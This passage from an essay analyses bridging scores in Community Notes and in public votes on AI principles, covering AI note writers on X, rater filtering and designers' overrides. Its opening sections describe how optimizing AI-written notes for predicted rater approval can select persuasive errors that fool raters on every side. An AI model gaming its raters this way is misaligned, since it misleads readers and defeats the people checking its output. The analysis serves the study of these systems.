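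Optimizing for a score can make the score worse evidence of quality, even if raters don't change their behavior. Suppose 5 percent of a model's drafts contain a persuasive error that makes raters of every viewpoint prefer them to any accurate draft. If the model submits a random draft, there is a 5 percent chance that the draft contains such an error. If it writes three drafts and submits the one with the highest score, the chance is 14 percent, and with 100 drafts it is over 99 percent. Training on the score has a similar effect, because it makes whatever scores well more common. A high score could therefore be good evidence about notes by people who were simply trying to be accurate, but poor evidence about notes that software selected for their scores.

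Li and colleagues want human raters to remain the only judges of which notes appear. This would stop a note that the software wrongly expected people to like, but not one that misled people on both sides, because the model learns to win the approval of the same raters who must catch its mistakes. As a partial remedy, they suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters hear objections they would not have thought of.

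The paper also warns that models might settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggests rewarding them for trying new approaches. Elsewhere it comes closer to the definitional reading, describing Community Notes as a system that could "illuminate the contours of agreement" without enforcing a single truth. The two descriptions set different goals for training, because a bland note that everyone accepts shows where people agree but does little to inform them.

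### AI note writers on X

X has put much of this idea into practice. Since September 2025, it has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI system that proposes notes, the Community Writer, which the Community Notes team runs itself. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that reached "Helpful" status.

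The Community Writer uses predictions of raters' approval at nearly every stage. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on Community Notes data, then write up to three drafts each, and another model, trained on past ratings and outcomes, picks the best. Further checks remove drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After a note starts to collect ratings, the system deletes it if it looks likely to fail.

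X also rewards every AI writer for winning approval by letting it submit more notes. A writer's hit rate is the number of its notes rated "Helpful" minus the number rated "Not Helpful", divided by its total number of notes, leaving out notes that few people have seen. A writer with 25 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 20 percent and can submit up to 500 notes a day, while a writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit only 50.

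These rules save raters' scarce time. The Community Writer's notes used only 22 percent of all ratings. But the rules also encourage AI writers to avoid subjects on which notes seldom pass. The model that chooses posts learns from which earlier posts got a helpful note. Notes on immigration pass much less often than notes on scams, so the model would probably come to favor posts about scams. An accurate note about immigration would then be missing because no AI had written it, not because raters had rejected it.

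Miller and colleagues say they aim to maximize the number of helpful notes that appear on X. They cite the medical reviewers' study of vaccine notes as evidence that Community Notes is accurate, but those notes were written before AI writers could submit notes and before anyone had tuned one to earn good ratings.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a different AI writer on X. Raters found 13.1 percent of its notes helpful and rejected 1.1 percent, compared with 18.0 percent and 4.1 percent for human notes. The average scores were almost the same. One would expect this pattern from inoffensive writing, but timing could also explain it. The AI's notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which makes either verdict less likely.

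X has since given raters a larger part in writing notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. Raters can explain what is wrong with a draft instead of only rating it poorly, which makes the process more like Wikipedia's, where editors improve articles by arguing over them.

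### Votes without a consensus score

Recursive Public, another of the ten projects that OpenAI funded, used Polis-style voting but did not aim to extract a consensus. It was a collaboration between the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and Chatham House, a British policy institute. According to Moats and Ganguly, its organizers thought that too much emphasis on consensus could hide the variety of people's opinions. The project used language models to group related statements by theme and displayed the groups on a map. Representatives of vTaiwan said that they use statements only as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

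Recursive Public fits neither reading of a bridging score, because it did not use a score to decide what counted as the result. An organizer could still misrepresent opinion, for example by leaving a theme off the map, but participants could point this out in later discussions. The drawback is that a map of disagreements is hard to train a model on, since Constitutional AI needs principles that someone has to choose.

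Moats and Ganguly see the demand for consensus as one of several unexamined assumptions in OpenAI's program. They also doubt that the most widely shared values are very useful in practice. For example, American Republicans and Democrats may both value the wisdom of elders, but it is unclear how that should change a chatbot's behavior. Another of the funded projects, *Case Law for AI Policy*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between responses to specific situations, such as a guest refusing to leave an apartment. People who agree on a principle may disagree about such a case, and a bridging score for the principle would not reveal the disagreement.

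### Do AI developers still use bridging?

AI projects clearly use bridging for writing notes, but for setting the rules that AI models follow, the evidence points more to experiments than to regular use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, concludes that efforts to make the governance of AI alignment more democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although major AI companies have explored them. The wording is cautious, and a company could use public votes without announcing it.

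OpenAI did not have to apply the program's results to its models. Several teams told Moats and Ganguly that the company did not seem very interested in their results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. Marci Harris of the civic technology organization POPVOX called such exercises "market research" if nothing depends on them. The term also fits because these projects treated their scores as information about what people want, which a company can use or ignore.

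*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) develops a method for learning, from a sample of votes, which range of opinions a group finds acceptable. It suggests that this range could be used to filter an AI model's responses or to help set the reward in training. The paper treats what counts as consensus as a normative choice, which fits the definitional reading. But the model would learn from predicted votes, which on that reading can't replace people's votes on its actual responses.

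## What may designers override if agreement is only evidence?

An override is a designer's decision to block or change a result of the bridging score. Suppose a note about a children's medicine passes on Community Notes with support from both sides, and a pharmacist then finds that it states ten times the correct dose. If agreement is evidence that the note is accurate, the pharmacist has better evidence, and the designers have a reason to take the note down. If agreement defines consensus, her discovery shows that the consensus is dangerous, but not that the system misreported it.

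### What each reading permits

On the evidential reading, the more reliable a check is, the more it should count against a score. In the earlier example, approval from one Green and one Blue rater raised the probability that a note was accurate to 87 percent. Suppose a reviewer who judges 95 percent of notes correctly then calls the note inaccurate. If her mistakes are unrelated to the raters', the probability falls to 26 percent. If she judged only 70 percent of notes correctly, it would fall to 74 percent, and the note would still probably be accurate.

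By the same reasoning, designers could give more weight to raters with good records, or replace raters with a model that predicted accuracy better. The models that now help write notes don't qualify, because they predict ratings rather than accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review described several erroneous notes by AI writers that human raters kept off the site, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen". These examples show that raters can catch some of the errors AI writers make, but not that raters are generally better judges than models.

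If agreement between opposed groups defines consensus, designers may repair only the procedure. They can fix a bug, such as the one that made Polis show all statements with equal weight, or correct bad clustering if they intended the groups to match real camps. They can't remove a statement from the consensus for being unwise, but they can report it accurately and refuse to act on it.

| Designer's action | If agreement is evidence of quality | If agreement defines the consensus |
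|---|---|---|
| Removing fake accounts | Permitted | Permitted |
| Blocking an item that an expert finds false | Permitted if the expert's judgment outweighs the score | Not permitted, though organizers may decline to act on the item |
| Giving some raters more weight | Permitted if their records show better judgment | Permitted only if the rules of the vote provide for it |
| Replacing raters with a model | Permitted if the model predicts quality better | Not permitted |
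| Changing the formula | Permitted if the new one tracks quality better | Permitted for future votes, for reasons such as fairness |

The last row gives designers a good deal of power even on the definitional reading. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) describes the result on X as a "computational consensus", defined by algorithmic classification without deliberation among the raters. Somebody has to choose the algorithm. In the imaginary town, an organizer who wanted the cycle path could multiply the approval rates, and one who wanted the late bus could use the lower rate. Choosing after seeing the votes would override the result while appearing only to calculate it. The definitional reading therefore requires organizers to settle the formula before anyone votes.

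### Community Notes' rule against changing single notes

The most obvious override would be to change an individual note's status. In the Asterisk interview with Baxter and colleagues, the product designer Lucas Neumann said that X had never done this and had no button to promote or demote a note. Coleman said that if something goes wrong, the problem is with the system, not the note, so the team would "rather take down the whole system" and improve it than take down a note. X also tells users that its teams cannot edit or modify notes.

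The rule has an exception for notes that violate the platform's own rules, and anyone can report such a note. The author of a post can also request additional review of a note on the post. This is consistent with the rule if the review consists of more ratings.

X has had notes checked for accuracy, which makes sense only if raters can approve an inaccurate one. Coleman's explanation that whether a note appears is up to "the people, not a company" could suggest that X treats the ratings as correct by definition, but he also said that the team evaluated the accuracy of notes before showing them widely. X reports in its introduction to Community Notes that professional reviewers have rated most notes highly on accuracy and have rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate. The second result is fairly easy to achieve, since a note that divides the reviewers doesn't count as a failure.

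X therefore treats the ratings as fallible and still promises not to correct them one at a time. Keeping that promise can mean leaving inaccurate results in place, which could not happen if agreement between opposed groups were the definition of consensus.

The rule does not stop X from changing the system, and X has added general conditions that can block a note with a high intercept. One is a diligence score, which draws on raters' complaints about problems such as poor sources. X also invites randomly selected users to rate notes, and their ratings can lead X to withhold a note that its regular raters approved.

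Random invitations help because regular raters are an unusual group. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users supply a disproportionate share of the ratings. These users are more polarized than other participants, and raters in general tend to return to posts by the same authors. Randomly invited users should better indicate how ordinary readers will react to a note, which is what matters for Coleman's goal of informing people. But invited users may know less about the subject, so they aren't necessarily better at spotting an error.

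A general condition differs from an override only if the designers don't write it with particular notes in mind. X could adopt a general rule, such as blocking every note that cites a certain newspaper, to remove one embarrassing note. A useful test is whether the designers would adopt the rule without knowing which existing notes it would remove. They could write it after auditing one sample of notes, then check whether it also removes inaccurate notes from a second sample.

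Outsiders can check part of this, because X publishes the code and the ratings. If an employee secretly changed a note's status, someone who ran the code on the published ratings would get a different result. But for now, X still chooses the formula. It develops the scoring code internally and exports it to the public repository when it deploys an update. It invites outsiders to suggest alternative scoring methods outside the core algorithm, and has been exploring ways for them to contribute to the core. Baxter said that the scoring code already included some outside contributions and that he would love the people to write the algorithm itself.

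### How raters earn their influence

X also decides whose ratings count. In the 2022 version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the software fitted the model once and gave each note a provisional label. It then compared each rater's early ratings with those labels and kept only raters whose ratings matched at least 66 percent of the time.

Raters who had also written notes additionally needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one, and an average intercept of at least 0.05 across their notes. Together, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings before final scoring.

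The comparison used only the first five ratings on a note, and only if raters gave them within 48 hours. At that stage raters couldn't see the note's label or download other people's ratings, so they couldn't improve their records by copying. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes a later version with an extra penalty for rating an abusive note helpful:

rater helpfulness = (matching ratings − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / all eligible ratings

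A rater with 45 matches out of 50 scores 0.90. Rating one abusive note helpful would lower her score to 0.70, and rating a second would lower it to 0.50, below the 0.66 cut-off.

If the votes define the consensus, this filter is hard to defend. In the imaginary town, 60 percent of each camp approves of the late bus. Suppose the organizers removed half of the bus's opponents, 12 Greens and 8 Blues, because they had often disagreed with the results of earlier votes. Support would rise to 75 percent in each camp without anyone changing their mind.

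The filter is easier to defend if agreement is evidence, because careless or malicious raters make the evidence worse. But a rater's record measures how often she agrees with other people, not how often she is right. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy when most raters judge well, but not when something misleads nearly all of them. If four of the ten notes in a rater's record rest on forgeries that fool everyone else, and she alone checks the sources and rejects those four, she matches only 60 percent of the labels and loses her influence, while the raters who believed the forgeries keep theirs.

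The filter is less severe on ordinary political disagreement, because divisive notes usually stay at "Needs More Ratings" and notes with that status don't count toward a rater's record. A rater can, without penalty, reject every note that only the other side likes. She is penalized for departing from a result that both sides supported, and that result is usually, but not always, the better judgment.

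### Does auditing raters against the consensus distort their ratings?

In September 2022, X gave contributors a more visible reason to agree with the result by introducing Rating Impact, a personal score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach consensus-based auditing and argues that it discourages people from giving their own opinion.

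Their mathematical model treats a rating as a mixture of what the rater thinks and what she expects the consensus to be. Suppose five raters privately think a note deserves 0.9 and five think it deserves 0.2, so the average opinion is 0.55. All ten expect a final result of 0.9. If they give equal weight to their own opinion and the expected result, the five critics each report 0.55 instead of 0.2, and the average rating is 0.725. In the model, adding more raters does not remove this error, because the new raters also shift their ratings toward the result they expect.

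Alimohammadi and colleagues then examined Community Notes data from June 2022 to May 2023. After the change, the share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained there were closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change, viewpoint became a weaker predictor of ratings, with the correlation falling from 0.79 to 0.53.

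The share of posts whose first note eventually became helpful also rose less on controversial topics (from about 6 to 13 percent) than on others (from about 6 to 20 percent). Raters on the smaller side gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that consensus-based auditing distorts contributors' behavior and reduces the representation of informative minority views. The data fit that explanation, but other events could have had similar effects. X began showing notes to everyone in the United States in October 2022, the month the researchers used as their dividing line. At about that time, it also relaxed its definition of a helpful note, which would help most on subjects where many notes were close to passing. The researchers did not check whether the minority's ratings had been more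 accurate than the majority's. Their study is therefore better evidence that dissent declined than that useful information was lost.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) suggests that the change began earlier. The study compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after X replaced its supermajority rule with bridging at the end of February 2022. In March, six months before Rating Impact, raters' positions began to look less like two separate camps. The result held among contributors active in both periods.

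They also built a network of who rated whose notes well or badly, without using the viewpoint factors. The share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent, but contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups, with the score for that split falling from 0.74 to 0.65.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that bridging encouraged contributors to look beyond their own side, a more favorable account of much the same movement toward the middle. To tell open-mindedness from conformity, researchers would need to know whether the ratings got better. Bertani and colleagues asked ten outside evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither study shows how much of the change was conformity.

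As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters who are more predictable. The software would fit the usual model, then weight each rater by one divided by the average squared difference between her ratings and the model's predictions. A rater whose typical difference is 0.2 gets a weight of 25, and one whose typical difference is 0.4 gets about 6. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep her influence, because the model learns her viewpoint and predicts the disagreement.

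On data from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent and the median error by 28 percent. As with Goyal and colleagues' method, better predictions of ratings don't necessarily identify accurate notes, and the new weights could still penalize a rater who spots a forgery. Suppose a more trusting rater differs from the model's predictions by 0.1 on each of ten notes. She does the same on nine of them, but the tenth rests on a forgery, and she gives it 0 where the model predicts 0.9. Her average squared error is 0.09 and his is 0.01, so she gets one ninth of his weight.

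If agreement is only evidence of quality, the best record of how well raters judge accuracy would come from a source other than the ratings. X could have its professional reviewers check a sample of notes, compare the raters' judgments with theirs, and give more weight to raters who had judged accuracy well. But raters who knew this might start to guess what the reviewers would think. Community Notes would then become a poor imitation of professional fact-checking, and people who distrust the professionals would have less reason to trust the notes.

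### Why leave a wrong result in place?

If professionals can identify some of the approved notes that are wrong, X needs a justification for refusing to remove them. One is that reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that 975 of 1,000 displayed notes are accurate, the rate that medical reviewers found for vaccine notes, and that a reviewer judges 95 percent of notes correctly. If she removes every note she thinks is false, she will remove about 24 of the 25 inaccurate notes and about 49 of the accurate ones.

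This argument is weaker than it looks. Designers who think a false note does more than twice the harm of a missing accurate one would still want the reviewer to have this power. They could also require three reviewers to agree. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, the panel would remove 21 of the inaccurate notes and almost none of the accurate ones. Their mistakes are not really independent, and reviewers often disagree on difficult posts, but a careful panel could probably correct more errors than it caused.

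The stronger arguments concern who would control the panel. A social media company has advertisers, politicians and its own executives to consider. It could influence the outcome just by choosing which notes to send for review. If it sent only notes that criticized Greens, every removal could be correct and the remaining notes would still be more favorable to Greens. A government would also find it harder to pressure a company into removing a note if the company had no means of doing so.

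Designers also can't easily make an exception for cases in which they feel certain, because a biased person can feel as certain as a well-informed one. A rule against overriding single results is useful because designers can't reliably tell which of their own exceptions are good. The rule is justified even if some results are wrong, as long as leaving results alone does less harm over many cases than letting these designers change them.

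Overriding notes could also either protect or damage trust. Coleman said that Community Notes began partly because many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans believed that fact-checkers were biased. If X removed 21 false notes after a fair review, some readers might conclude that X had approved all the others. But leaving a dangerous note up for days could damage trust too.

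The threat to take down the whole system does little to correct single errors. If 97.5 percent of notes are accurate, X would have to hide 39 accurate notes for each false one, and nobody would do that over one note. A false note stays up until enough raters change their minds or X changes a general rule, and after two weeks its status normally locks.

The rule also prevents X from publishing an accurate note that raters left hidden, and such notes are common. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, where the researchers knew which notes were helpful, and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful ones. But if X could publish these notes at will, it would have the power that Community Notes was meant to take away from it. A better remedy is to change the conditions for publishing all notes, as X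 did when it began to publish some with fewer ratings.

A binding rule is most reasonable when errors are rare and do limited harm, and when the designers have a strong interest in particular results. The note with the wrong dose of medicine doesn't meet the condition about harm. X could remove it under the existing exception if its platform rules prohibited dangerous medical advice. But X writes those rules, so it decides how narrow the exception is. If it ever made misleading notes a violation, it would have the power to override notes that it says it doesn't want.

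### Final without being right

Criminal trials, Rawls's example of an imperfect procedure, can reach the wrong verdict, but the law has long restricted reopening them. In the United States, the rule against double jeopardy generally prevents prosecutors from retrying a person for the same offense after a jury acquits him, even if he later confesses. The acquittal doesn't make him innocent. Newspapers can report the confession, and his victim can still sue him for damages.

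The rule and X's exist for similar reasons. A government has the resources to keep trying someone until it gets the verdict it wants. If each trial carried a 10 percent risk of convicting an innocent person, five trials would carry a 41 percent risk. A company that could reopen any note it disliked would have a similar advantage over the note's raters.

But the law protects acquittals much more strongly than convictions, which defendants can appeal. A displayed note is more like a conviction, since it is a public finding against the author of a post. The comparison is therefore a better argument for leaving hidden notes hidden than for leaving false notes on display. It suggests a one-sided rule, under which an independent body could remove a displayed note that it found to be false but could never display a note that raters had not approved. This rule would suit designers who worry more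 about showing bad notes than about missing good ones. However, if the body were captured, it could still protect its favorite politicians by removing the notes on their posts.

Since 2005, the Court of Appeal in England and Wales has been able to order a new trial after an acquittal for certain serious crimes if new and compelling evidence appears. Parliament defined the exception in advance, and prosecutors have to convince judges that a case falls within it. An exception for dangerous notes could work the same way, with a published test and someone outside the company to apply it.

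### Overriding a principle for an AI model

When developers let the public choose principles for an AI model, they face the same question but have less to check the results against. Suppose 80 percent of each opinion group approves of the principle "If a user seems depressed, the AI should tell the user's family," but the developer wants to leave it out. The developer's reason determines whether leaving it out corrects the result or merely replaces it.

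If the developer thinks the vote misrepresents what people want, it could test this by showing participants specific cases, such as an adult who has asked the model to keep a conversation private. If only 30 percent of each group still wanted the model to contact the adult's family, the developer would have better evidence of their preferences than the original vote. Overriding the vote on that evidence would be a true correction, because Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on principles from a public vote, treated the bridging score as a measure of the public's preferences.

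Alternatively, the developer might think the principle is wrong because it violates users' privacy or would discourage them from seeking help. That may be an excellent reason to reject the principle, but it isn't evidence that the public doesn't want it. The developer is now judging what is right rather than what people want, so it needs an independent standard, such as a privacy law, a list of rights or clinical guidance on confidentiality. Without one, the developer is only saying that it disagrees with the public.

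A third possible reason is that the principle would be expensive or bad for business. A company may be entitled to act on that reason, but it should say so openly and not describe the decision as protecting users.

The developer should state a standard that others can also apply. Words such as "harmful" and "irrelevant" are so broad that a moderator could use them to exclude almost anything. The developer could test its decisions by giving an outside panel the written standard and 40 statements, 20 of which it had excluded, without revealing which ones or how people had voted. If the panel excluded mostly the same statements, the standard would explain the developer's choices. If the panel also rejected many that the developer had kept, the developer would have to explain why it had applied the standard to some statements and not to others. Outsiders could then partly check human judgments,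 as they can check Community Notes by rerunning its code.

A complete ban on overriding individual results would be riskier for principles than for notes. A false note affects one post, or copies of the same image, while a bad principle can affect every conversation a model has. Developers can also train a model on a principle and see what goes wrong before releasing the model, and it would be strange to forbid them to use what they learn. But a developer has an even more direct interest in the outcome, since the principles could restrict how it makes money or what its model says about the company.

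These considerations favor giving the developer limited power to override the vote, rather than unlimited power or none. The developer could publish its grounds for excluding principles before the vote, so that participants know what they are deciding. Rawls's principles of justice similarly rule out some policies before a majority chooses among the rest. After the vote, the developer could reject a principle only on those grounds or on new evidence, and only if an outside body agreed.

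Any such arrangement depends on the developer promising to use the principles that survive. OpenAI did not promise this to the teams it funded in 2023, so it was free to ignore their results entirely and had no need to override individual principles.
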